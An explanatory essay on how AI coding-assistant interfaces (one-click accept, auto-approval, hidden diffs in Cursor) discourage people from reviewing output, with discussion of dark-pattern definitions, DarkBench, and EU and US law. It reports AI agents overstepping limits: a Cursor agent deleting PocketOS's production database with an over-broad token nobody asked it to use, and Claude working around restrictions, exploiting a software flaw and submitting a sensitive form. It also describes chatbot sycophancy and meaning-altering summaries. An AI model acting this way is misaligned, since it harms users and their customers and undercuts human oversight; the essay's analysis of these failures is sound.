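# How the design of AI assistants discourages people from checking their output

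## What there is to check, and why people skip it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or Claude Code, is a product in which a language model writes code, answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. Language models make mistakes that tend to look much like the correct work around them, so somebody has to check the output. How much people check depends partly on them and partly on the interface, including what appears on the screen, which button is nearest and what happens if the user does nothing. Many assistants let a person accept a result with one key or click, while judging it takes minutes. Critics call some of these interfaces dark patterns, a term for designs that steer people into choices against their own interests.

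The problem is easiest to see in programming, because people can usually check whether code works, and because programmers have used these assistants in every form so far.

### One discount rule, three assistants

In *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, Lau and Guo (2025) surveyed 90 tools and found that products had moved through three eras, from autocomplete to chat to agents. The big code editors now include all three, so a programmer could use any of them for a small job, such as making a shop's website take 10% off any order of $100 or more.

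With autocomplete, the programmer types the first line of a function and a suggested continuation appears in grey under the cursor. Pressing Tab accepts it. Suppose orders of $100 or more should get 10% off, but the suggested code applies the discount only when the total is *greater than* 100, so an order of exactly $100 gets no discount. The mistake is in one line, where the programmer is already looking, and catching it takes a few seconds.

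With chat, the programmer describes the rule to a chatbot in a browser, gets back a block of code with an explanation, and copies the code into the project. Now there are perhaps twenty lines to check, and the chatbot may never have had access to the shop's own code. If the shop stores its prices in cents, a comparison with 100 that was meant as dollars gives the discount to everyone who spends a dollar. The programmer can catch this only by knowing the shop's code or testing the new code. Copying by hand does at least create a pause before the code enters the project.

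A coding agent is an assistant that edits files and runs commands over many steps. Given the same instruction, it might search the project, change the pricing code, the basket page and the confirmation email, run the shop's tests, and add a column to the database to record who got the discount. That gives the user many more places to check. Some agents propose a plan first. Before a command runs, the user may see a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse that one action. Afterwards there is a diff, which shows the lines a change adds to and removes from a file. In Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, removals are red and additions are green, and each edit has its own Keep and Undo buttons, so a user can keep nine good edits and undo one bad one (*Reviewing and controlling agent changes*).

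Then the programmer can start the website and place a test order. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, tells users of its Copilot app to ask what changed, whether the code runs and whether it actually works before they accept an agent's changes. The last thing to check is the pull request, a set of proposed changes that a team reviews before adding it to the shared project.

The errors here are often harder to see than a misplaced "greater than" sign. For example, if one edit takes 10% off on the basket page and another takes 10% off again on the checkout page, a customer with a $100 order pays $81. Either edit would be fine alone, so a reviewer finds the error only by considering both files together or by placing an order.

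### Reading the code and allowing the action

An agent's user has two jobs that are easy to confuse, review and approval. Review means reading generated code or an answer closely enough to judge whether it is right. Approval means allowing the agent to take an action, such as running a command, and a user can approve many commands in a row without reviewing any code.

Even people who check carefully can miss changes that the interface doesn't show them. Visual Studio Code lists the files an agent has edited so that the user can review them, but the list covers only edits made with the agent's editing tools. Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that changes made through terminal commands or scripts don't appear there and that the user has to look for them separately. If the agent rewrites the shop's price file with a short script, the user can read every highlighted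 line and never see the change.

Review and approval also differ in timing. The user has to approve or refuse a command before it runs, since refusing one that deletes something is pointless afterwards. Review can usually wait, because the agent's edits haven't reached the shop's customers yet, whether the agent saves them straight to the working folder or leaves them unsaved until the user accepts them. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* advises inspecting the diff before committing, merging or opening a pull request.

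Many products nonetheless have an auto-approval setting that lets users give up step-by-step approval. Google's coding agent proposes a plan and asks the user to approve it. With Auto Approve Mode on, the agent then carries out the plan without stopping for a check at each step, so the user has approved the plan without seeing the individual steps. Google's *Unleash Your Development Superpowers* recommends this mode for routine tasks. Even when the prompts stay on, people look less closely at each one as they repeat (approval fatigue).

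### Too much trust and too little

People skip review partly because it is dull. *In-line assistance* (2023), a note by a programmer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how an assistant interrupts the writing of code with one small code review after another. Reading code is a different mental activity from writing it, and most programmers enjoy it less. As they tire, they review the code less carefully.

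The same note lists biases that make matters worse. The main one is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, even when the evidence is right. Another is a version of the sunk cost fallacy, in which a programmer spends twenty minutes making a suggestion work when writing the code from scratch would have taken five. Seeing a suggestion on the screen also makes it hard to think of a different solution. These are observations from practice, not experimental results, but they are specific and could apply to diligent, capable programmers.

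People also skip checking because skipping usually causes no problems. If the last thirty suggestions were fine, checking the thirty-first feels like a waste of time, and it probably is. Thoughtworks' *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024) warned that a few good experiences with an assistant are enough to make people less vigilant.

Overreliance is accepting AI output with an error that a reasonable check would have caught. If no sensible amount of reading would have revealed the error, the user was unlucky. Checking everything is a bad goal, partly because users can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which is rejecting good output. For example, a programmer who throws away a correct discount function and writes a new one loses half an hour and may add a bug.

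A little arithmetic shows what a better one looks like. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a review catches the error, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of doing the review. Reviewing pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

As an invented example, if the discount code has a 5% chance of being wrong (*p*), a careful read catches 80% of such errors, and a bad discount would cost the shop $2,000 (*L*), then the read is worth $80 on average. Ten minutes of a programmer's time costs less than that. For the colour of a button on a page nobody visits, *L* is close to zero, so a careful read isn't worth the time. People with automation bias act as if *p* were lower than it is.

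Counting how often people accept an assistant's output is not enough to measure overreliance. Thoughtworks ran into this problem with a GitHub study that reported a 15% increase in the rate at which pull requests merged. The increase could mean that the code was better, or that people were trusting it too much and merging larger changes faster. The acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions shown to users that they accept, has the same problem. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong.

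### From single lines to hours of work

When GitHub launched Copilot in 2021, its users judged a line or a few lines of code at a time. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, produced whole blocks. Lau and Guo date the move toward autonomous agents to 2024 and 2025.

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, gave the name "vibe coding" to what some people were already doing with these tools. In a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)), he wrote, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." When he got an error message, he pasted it back without comment, which usually fixed the error. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could readily understand.

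He also wrote that this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". An error in a throwaway project does almost no harm, so leaving the diffs unread is sensible and hardly counts as overreliance. The habit becomes a problem when it moves to code that other people depend on. By April 2025 Thoughtworks was strongly cautioning against vibe coding for production code, while accepting it for prototypes.

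Lau and Guo describe "conversational programmers", such as product managers and marketers, who have an agent build a working demo but cannot read the code behind it. A diff is no use to them, so they can only check the demo by trying it.

Then the agents got much better. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Programmers' habits changed in response. In *The third era of AI software development*, Michael Truell, who runs the company behind the code editor Cursor, gives figures from early 2026. In March 2025 Cursor had about two and a half times as many Tab completion users as agent users. A year later it had twice as many agent users as Tab users, and most users never pressed the Tab key. Agents running unattended on their own cloud machines made 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged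 internally.

Such an agent works for hours, then returns logs, video recordings and live previews "rather than diffs", according to Truell. He presents this as a gain because the user can judge the result quickly. It is a gain, but it is a different check from reading a diff. A video of a $120 order going through at $108 is quick to watch and quite convincing, but it leaves an order of exactly $100 untested. Truell sells these agents, which is a reason for caution about his prediction that they will soon do the vast majority of development work, but the shift in usage has already happened.

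People also run several agents at once. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Lau and Guo had identified this in 2025 as an unsolved design problem, in which one person has to review edits from several agents that work on different parts of a project and finish at unpredictable times.

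### Why better models still need checking

As models improve and *p* falls, many reviews are no longer worth the time they take. A programmer who reads every line of routine code in 2026 as closely as a careful Copilot user did in 2021 is probably wasting time.

But between the first week of January 2026 and the autumn, AI edits per developer on Cursor nearly tripled, and the size of the median pull request more than doubled. The error rate per edit would have to fall by almost two thirds to keep the number of errors per developer the same, and perhaps it has. Thoughtworks pointed out that larger pull requests are also harder to review, so *d* goes down just as there is more to catch. Teams do still reject some work. In June 2026, between 59% and 67% of the pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents merged, depending on the length of the conversation behind them, though some of the rest surely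 failed to merge for reasons other than bad code.

The other change is in *L*, because agents now act on real systems. In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. Railway, which hosted the database, published an account of the deletion, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a Railway access token, in effect a password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send one deletion command. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the work required. Railway's interface for programs deleted the database at once, whereas a person who deleted it through the website would have had 48 hours to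 undo it.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. It also lists significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all of the data. PocketOS's founder blamed the systems around the model more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) recounts his objection that a single call could wipe a volume and its backups without any confirmation. Railway and PocketOS each had reasons to blame someone else, but they agree that the confirmation step was missing, and Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

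Code review would not have prevented this, because the damage came from a command, not the code. Stopping it would have required a person to refuse the command, a token with less access, or a delay on Railway's side.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases in which the company's own model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but a user cannot take back a form that has already reached someone else's server, so only a check before the agent submitted it could have prevented the mistake.

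## When a design that discourages checking is a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they didn't mean to do, such as buying something or signing up for a service. A programmer who accepts an AI agent's changes without reading them hasn't bought anything by mistake, so the term doesn't obviously fit. Whether it does depends on which of its many definitions is used.

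### What the definitions require

Brignull's definition of a dark pattern requires intent. Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, quote a longer version in which he describes interfaces carefully crafted, with a solid understanding of psychology, to trick people, and adds that "they are not mistakes". Their own definition also includes intent, describing cases where designers use their knowledge of human behaviour, and of what users want, to build deceptive functions that are not in the user's best interest. They collected 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and the news, and sorted them into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking (hiding or delaying relevant information), forced action, and interface interference (favouring some actions over others on the screen).

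Some of these don't fit the definition. A pop-up that makes the same request every day is annoying, but it hides nothing. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) found this kind of mismatch throughout the field. It compared 19 definitions from papers, regulators and legislation. Eight mention the designer's intent, eleven mention subverting users' intentions or preferences, and only four mention harm to users.

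Mathur and colleagues looked for what dark patterns have in common instead of proposing another definition. They argued that all of them alter either the choices users have or the information users receive. They then asked why that might be wrong. If the concern is users' welfare, a dark pattern is an interface that benefits its designer at users' expense. If the concern is autonomy, it is an interface that undermines users' decisions, even when users end up no worse off.

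Three tests could determine whether a design that discourages checking is a dark pattern. The first is whether the designer intended people to check less. The second is whether people check less than they would with a neutral design. The third is whether users end up worse off by their own standards.

Intent, effect and harm each require different evidence. Evidence of intent usually appears only in internal documents. Showing an effect requires an experiment, and such experiments exist for ordinary websites. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood that people signed up for a suspicious service. The position paper *Towards an Understanding of Dark Pattern Privacy Harms* (2021) suggests a different measure, the effort a user needs to avoid or overcome a design's influence.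 Harm is the hardest to establish, because people's interests differ and somebody has to say what the user would have had otherwise. For checking, the earlier arithmetic on when a review is worth doing supplies part of that baseline.

### Four invented designs

Suppose the shop owner from the discount example uses an agent with one of the following hypothetical designs.

| Design | Did the designer intend less checking? | Do people check less? | Are users worse off? |
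|---|---|---|---|
| An "Accept all" button larger than "Review" | Unknown without internal evidence | Probably | Yes for the shop's prices, no for a throwaway project |
| A bug that hides some changes | No | Yes | Yes, when a hidden change is wrong |
| A no-questions mode that users asked for | Yes, at the users' request | Yes, by their own choice | Occasionally, and then perhaps badly |
| A faint notice that answers may be wrong | Possibly | Possibly not | Only if a readable notice would have led to useful checks |

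The large "Accept all" button is an example of what Gray and colleagues call false hierarchy, in which one option looks more important than another that should be its equal. Their example is an installer that labels the "express" option as recommended and prints the "custom" option in grey, so that it looks disabled. To measure the effect of the large button, the company could show half its users two equal buttons instead. If 35% of the users with equal buttons opened the diff, compared with 20% of those with the large button, the layout would be keeping 15 in every hundred users from looking. Those users lose money if they are changing the prices in a shop and skip a careful read that was worth $80 and cost less than that. If they are making a game for the weekend, they may just save ten minutes. The designer may have enlarged the button because most people press it, which is normal practice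 and not evidence of an intent to trick anyone.

A bug can hide a change without anyone intending it to. If the list of changed files stops at fifty and the price file is the fifty-first, the owner can read the whole list and still miss the change. Because nobody planned this, it can't be a dark pattern by Brignull's definition. Gray and colleagues would call it an anti-pattern, the designer's word for plain bad design. But the effect on the owner is the same as if the assistant had hidden the file on purpose. If the company then learned of the bug and left it in because users accept more changes when the list is short, most people would judge it differently, even though the screen looked the same. Gray and colleagues ask whether an interface that nobody designed as a trick can become a dark pattern later.

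The no-questions mode shows why harm alone is a poor test of whether a design is a dark pattern. An owner who is tired of permission prompts reads a plain description of the mode and switches it on. A month later the agent deletes the order history, which the owner might have prevented with the prompts on. But the owner knew about that risk and accepted it for the sake of speed, much as people accept the risk of using a chainsaw. If every product that sometimes hurts its users counted as a dark pattern, the term would be useless.

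The shop's customers are at risk as well as the owner, and they never agreed to let an agent work unsupervised on their orders. Mathur and colleagues discuss the same problem in games that reward players for letting the company spam their friends. The player may happily accept the reward even though the spam bothers other people. This risk to others is a good reason to restrict a no-questions mode on systems that hold other people's data, but it doesn't mean that the mode tricked the owner.

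The faint notice is the reverse of the bug because it might involve bad intent but have no effect. Small grey text under the answer tells the user that the assistant can make mistakes. Gray and colleagues would classify this as hidden information, along with a bank's sign-up page that put the box for opting out of data sales in a long block of small print. A company might well make the notice faint so that nobody worries about it. But if an experiment found that users checked no more often when the text was large and black, the faintness would have made no difference, and the company would have attempted a dark pattern and failed. That result is quite possible, since the notice is the same under every answer and gives users no reason to doubt a particular one.

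### Bad design, nudges and fair conveniences

A sensible rule is that a design that discourages checking is a dark pattern if it leads people to skip checks that they would have wanted to make and that were worth making, and if the company chose the design or knowingly kept it. This rule excludes the no-questions mode, and it excludes the bug until the company knows about it. It includes the large button where the stakes are high. Intent to mislead makes the conduct worse, but requiring proof of intent would exempt nearly every interface, since outsiders rarely get such proof.

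Steering alone does not make a design a dark pattern. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a measure that steers people in a direction but lets them go their own way. The standard example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. An editor that made "Review" the larger button would nudge users toward checking. A strict autonomy test has trouble distinguishing this design from one that steers users away from checking, and Mathur and colleagues concede that the test applies to designs whatever their results. The two designs differ in whose interests the steering serves. Thaler and Sunstein call needless friction "sludge", which would describe both a diff that takes four menus to open and an assistant that forced users to click through fifty trivial edits one at a time in the name of safety.

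A convenience is fair when the user chose it with a reasonable idea of the risk and can easily undo the choice. The no-questions mode would stop being fair if the company switched it on for everybody in an update, or kept offering it to users who had already said no. Gray and colleagues give the example of an Instagram pop-up about notifications that offered only "Not Now" and "OK", with no way to refuse for good.

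### How researchers apply the term to chatbots

Most research on dark patterns in AI assistants concerns what chatbots write, and the buttons around the text get much less attention. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built a set of 660 test prompts in six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products;
- user retention, or fostering a false friendship with the user;
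- sycophancy, or shading the truth to confirm the user's views;
- anthropomorphization, or presenting the chatbot as a person;
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation on request;
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it.

The researchers wrote some prompts by hand to provoke each dark pattern, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results. They then gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, producing 9,240 conversations, and used three of the 14 models to judge whether the pattern appeared. On average, it appeared in 48% of conversations. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Averages for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

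The prompts were meant to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often people encounter them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current products. The judging also shows signs of bias. For example, the judge from Google's Gemini family was more lenient about brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges were.

DarkBench's categories are a larger problem. Harmful generation is a dark pattern only in a very loose sense. If a user asks for an article in praise of starvation diets and the chatbot writes it, the article may be dangerous, but the chatbot didn't steer the user into anything. Sneaking is closer to the subject of checking, since a reader can catch a summary that alters the meaning of a contract only by going back to the contract. But DarkBench doesn't test whether anything discouraged the reader from doing so. It couldn't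 have tested a button or a notice, because the researchers sent their prompts directly to the models and not through the finished products.

Shi and colleagues dropped intent from their definition because it is hard to tell whether a model's behaviour was planned or came about by accident in training. Their definition covers manipulative or deceptive strategies that steer users toward beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt. They drew up a list from earlier research, tested it against 482 reported incidents and ended with eleven subcategories in five groups. The engagement group contains interaction padding (needlessly long replies), excessive flattery, and simulated emotional and sexual intimacy. The beliefs group contains sycophantic agreement and ideological steering. The privacy group contains unprompted intimacy probing and behavioural profiling through dialogue, and the decisions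 group contains brand favouritism and simulated authority. The last group covers opaque training data sources and opaque reasoning processes.

They then interviewed 34 regular users of chatbots, all in their late teens or twenties. Each person read eleven pairs of replies to the same request, one with a dark pattern and one without, and said whether either felt manipulative. Thirty-one of the 34 noticed the brand favouritism, in which the reply to a question about bedroom lighting recommended products and listed their prices. Nineteen noticed the padding, and half noticed the flattery. How well people thought they understood AI made no clear difference. The paper gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, which doesn't match its average of about 7.5 patterns out of 11 per person, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who saw the pattern only after the interviewer explained it. Both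 rates are probably higher than they would be in daily life, where people have no neutral reply to compare.

One participant read a reply that praised a user for giving up medication and found it heart-warming. After comparing it with a more careful reply, she wondered whether the user's decision was wrong and felt deceived by the first reply. Another participant, who gave her knowledge of AI the lowest rating, said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right" when it gave a flattering estimate of her abilities. People like her fail to check mainly because they never think of it.

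In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred the manipulative reply. The share was lowest for brand favouritism, at 1 in 31, and highest for opaque training data, at 10 in 19. In the training data scenario, the chatbot summarised a paywalled article, and one participant thought this was bad for society but liked it personally. As in the no-questions mode, a person who knowingly prefers the convenient answer hasn't been deceived, though the choice may harm somebody else.

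Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) give a third, broader list of 37 patterns in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation. They took the patterns from earlier lists for websites, games and social media, and looked for ways each could appear in a chatbot, especially one that people use for company or emotional support. They also count unintended effects. Some of the patterns are documented and others are hypothetical, so the total includes patterns that may not be in use.

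Neither DarkBench nor the other two lists includes discouraging review as a separate pattern. Shi and colleagues come closest with their last group, outputs that make verification difficult by obscuring where a claim came from or how the model reached it. Their scenario for opaque reasoning is a list of academic references that the chatbot appears to have invented. Joshi and colleagues note that chatbot interfaces often feel seamless and authoritative, which makes users less likely to question what they read. But they don't list this as a pattern, and their recommendations cover privacy, autonomy, emotional manipulation and money, not making answers easier to check.

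Their "reduced friction" entry does describe the right mechanism, since it covers interfaces that make one choice easy and push the alternative into the background. Their example is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break after a long conversation. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the way out is a small line of text reading "This was helpful". A pop-up with "Accept all" as the large button and "Review" as the small text would have the same design. Another entry, "bad defaults", would cover a no-questions mode that came switched on. Critics who call such designs dark patterns are therefore reasonably extending an established idea to a new case, but they can't cite these lists as having already classified it. The lists probably leave it out because they were drawn from shops and social networks, which want purchases or time from their users and gain little when someone accepts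 code unread.

"Dark pattern" can also refer to deceptive elements in what an assistant produces, which is a separate problem from deception in the assistant's own interface. Shi and colleagues mention a study by Krauß and colleagues in which ChatGPT, when asked for web designs, added deceptive elements that nobody had requested, such as layouts that play on the fear of missing out, and did not warn the user. If a shop owner asked for a sale page and got one with a fake countdown timer, reviewing the page would catch it. Otherwise the timer would deceive the shop's customers, even if the assistant's interface treated the owner fairly.

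### What the law covers

No major law in the European Union or the United States forbids discouraging people from reviewing an AI assistant's work, though several partly cover the practice.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has the most fitting language: it forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The test is the design's effect, and it doesn't require proof of intent or financial loss. The article also allows the European Commission to issue guidance on giving some choices more prominence than others, which is the issue with the large button.

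Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. That includes social networks and possibly sites where people publish code, but not private conversations with a chatbot or editors on a programmer's own machine. The smallest companies are exempt. Article 25 also does not apply to practices already covered by the EU's data-protection law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the directive covers most dealings between companies and consumers.

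That directive applies to chatbots that companies sell to consumers, but it protects what it calls transactional decisions, such as whether to buy or keep a product. The Commission reads the term broadly, to include a decision to keep using a service. It is much less clear whether accepting one answer without checking it is a transactional decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission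 proposed postponing them.

High-risk systems are mainly those that affect people's safety or their access to things such as jobs, credit and education. Software that ranks job applicants is an example. If its maker put a large "Accept ranking" button on the screen and hid the applications behind a menu, a regulator could reasonably object under Article 14. The article would not normally cover the coding agent that wrote the ranking software or a chatbot that answers general questions. Even for high-risk systems, the duty is to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. A vendor might try to meet this duty with a training page and leave the button as it is, although it would still have to show that people could oversee the system effectively.

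Kran and colleagues point to another part of the AI Act, its ban on manipulative techniques, which also applies to ordinary chatbots. The ban is narrower than their description suggests. It covers only techniques that impair a person's ability to decide and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a slightly larger button would rarely qualify.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does most of the enforcement, and it can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Among the invented designs, the large button would make a weak unfairness case, because the shop owner can avoid it by pressing the smaller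 one. The bug would make a stronger case, even though nobody intended it, because no amount of care would have revealed the missing file. The faint notice would matter most if the company had advertised its answers as reliable, since small print generally doesn't correct a misleading claim.

The FTC's largest cases on dark patterns have been about money. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million after the agency accused it of using confusing button layouts that let players run up charges with a single press. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. California's statutory definition covers designs with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", but the state applies it to consent under its privacy law. Joshi and colleagues explain that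 legal definitions concentrate on practices that get people to hand over something of value, usually money or data. A user who accepts unread code hands over neither, but Joshi and colleagues add that design researchers also worry about slower and less visible harms.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the act would ban design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6%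 of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text before it can become law.

The proposed ban sounds broad enough to include a misleading "Accept all" button, but the regulation concerns dealings between businesses and consumers, and EU law does not count a person acting for professional purposes as a consumer. Somebody asking a chatbot about a tax return at home would be protected, while a programmer using a coding agent at work probably would not. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal still needs careful study, including whether it would protect consumers well enough.

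## How editors make accepting easier than reading

The rule for when a review is worth doing, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, works in minutes as well as in dollars. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of containing an error (*p*), a review catches 60% of errors (*d*), and an error that gets through takes 200 minutes to repair (*L*). The review then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 minutes of repair work. The programmer should do the review if it takes 4 minutes (*c*), but skip it and accept the occasional breakage if it takes 9.

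An editor can turn a 4-minute review into a 9-minute one by making the programmer spend five minutes finding the changed files, even if the code and the model stay the same. A programmer who then skips the review is being reasonable, and a warning about automation bias won't help.

People can also skim. A one-minute skim that catches a quarter of errors is worth 2.5 minutes, for a net gain of 1.5 minutes. The 4-minute full review gains 2 minutes, so it beats the skim. If the full review takes 9 minutes, it loses 3, while the skim still gains 1.5. So when an editor makes reading harder, many people will probably skim the code and truthfully report that they looked at it.

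### One click for ten edits

How strongly an editor discourages review depends on how much longer reading takes than accepting. Suppose an agent has made ten edits, each with its own Keep button, and finding and pressing each button takes ten seconds. Accepting everything unread takes 100 seconds, so a 4-minute review that includes pressing the buttons adds only 2 minutes and 20 seconds. With a single "Keep All" button, the same review adds almost the full 4 minutes. Reading is no slower than before, but accepting now takes almost no time. One-key acceptance can therefore discourage review even when every diff stays visible.

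Ten buttons don't guarantee a review either, since anyone can press Keep ten times without reading.

Making acceptance easy also causes people to accept things by accident. On the forum Hacker News, several people replying to Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, complained that a click meant only to bring the terminal window to the front could select an answer to the agent's question. One said they had seen this happen with a click nowhere near the question.

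Buttons that cover every edit at once also make small errors hardly worth finding. *Per-change Keep/Undo buttons missing after Agent edits*, a bug report from a user of the code editor Cursor, describes a screen where "Undo All" was the only choice left. If nine edits out of ten are good, undoing all ten to remove the bad one does more harm than good. The user can still fix the bad edit by hand or ask the agent to do it, which is worth the trouble for a serious error but often not for a duplicated function or a misleading name, so these smaller flaws often stay.

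### Files that change before the user decides

Many coding agents write their edits to the user's files first and show the diff afterwards. This order is useful because the agent can then run the tests and the programmer can try the program. But it also means that a user who ignores the edits ends up with the new code, whereas they would have kept the old code if the agent had waited for permission.

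On Google's developer forum, ivan_terrible, a user of Google's editor for coding agents, Antigravity, asked in *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view* how accepting a change differed from ignoring it, given that the code was already in the file. Google's staff replied that accepting "integrates the proposed diff into your active file". The user pointed out that a commit, which records a version of the project, would include the changes whether or not anyone had accepted them. A second reply said that rejecting restores the old code and tells the agent that the suggestion was wrong, but it still didn't explain what accepting adds. If the user was right, the Accept button did little more than clear the highlighting, and pressing it didn't show that anyone had made a decision.

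The problem was more serious in Cursor, because one of its settings appeared to prevent it. Cursor's Auto-Run setting has an option named "Ask Every Time". In *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, Akrm_Al-Hakimi reported that the agent in a version from April 2026 kept editing files without asking, even with that option selected. A staff member replied that the setting covered only terminal commands and calls to outside tools. The user then posted the setting's description, which included "file writes", and the staff member conceded the point and promised to raise it with the team.

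Even Cursor's staff disagreed about what the setting did. In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, another thread on the company's forum, staff advised a user to turn Auto-Run off so that the agent would ask before applying changes. A programmer who follows this advice may check less than before, believing that the agent can't change files without asking.

Saving edits first is tolerable if they are easy to undo. Akrm_Al-Hakimi found that the usual shortcut, Ctrl+Z, did not undo the agent's edits. The staff recommended Cursor's checkpoints, automatic snapshots of the project taken before the agent starts work. Restoring a checkpoint can help a user who knows that something went wrong, but it removes the good edits along with the bad.

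### Cursor's missing diffs

In 2026 many Cursor users reported that they could no longer review an agent's changes one at a time. Some had run into a bug and others were using a new design that worked as the company intended, but the two looked much the same on the screen.

The bug appeared in mid-February. In the forum's main thread about it, *Only some diffs are shown when agent makes changes*, a user explained that after an agent had edited several functions or files, the editor highlighted only the first change. The other changes were in the files without highlighting or buttons. Users saw a counter reading "1 of 1" beside a chat that listed many edits, and one user's list of edited files counted only a line or two of much longer changes. In reply to a similar complaint, *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files*, staff confirmed that Cursor applied the remaining edits "silently".

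Hiding edits is worse than just slowing the review, because it lowers *d* as well as raising *c*. If half of the errors are in edits that the editor doesn't show, a careful reader catches 30% of them instead of 60%. The review is then worth 3 minutes, so even the 4-minute version takes longer than it is worth. The reader doesn't know this and is still reassured by the review.

The first workaround, the Review panel, was also unreliable. In *Agent mode no longer shows review/accept interface and applies file changes automatically*, staff told a user that the panel would show all the changes. But in their reply about silent edits, which concerned a slightly later version, staff warned that the panel had the same gap. They also recommended "git diff", a command that compares the files with the last recorded version. It doesn't depend on Cursor's highlighting, but by default it leaves out newly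 created files, and it mixes the agent's latest edits with any other uncommitted changes.

A user reported the bug again on 12 March. After Cursor 3 came out, staff wrote in *Incomplete agent diffs* that they had shipped several fixes but that the problem still came back from time to time. Cursor knew about the bug for months. The company tried repeatedly to fix it, and in February staff suggested going back to an older version, so it probably did not leave the bug in on purpose. But staff posted these warnings on a forum, and a programmer who never read it had little reason to suspect that a tidy diff was incomplete.

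### A setting with two names

Cursor 3 also deliberately changed how users review edits. It opens by default in a new Agents Window, where the default had "shifted toward session-level Review", as staff explained in the thread about bringing back per-change review. The user who complained saw one button for the whole conversation instead of a button for each change. It was labelled "Review +1181 -413", for 1,181 lines added and 413 removed. Staff said that per-change controls still existed and suggested settings to restore something similar, but gave no date for making them the default again.

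Cursor's Inline Diffs toggle controls whether the editor shows changes in red and green with Keep and Undo buttons. When it is off, Cursor keeps every edit automatically. The toggle was hard to find. In *Inline Review feature with keep/revert missing since recent updates*, staff told a user that the missing buttons were "not a bug". The toggle was in the older Editor Window and did not appear in the Agents Window, which the user now saw first.

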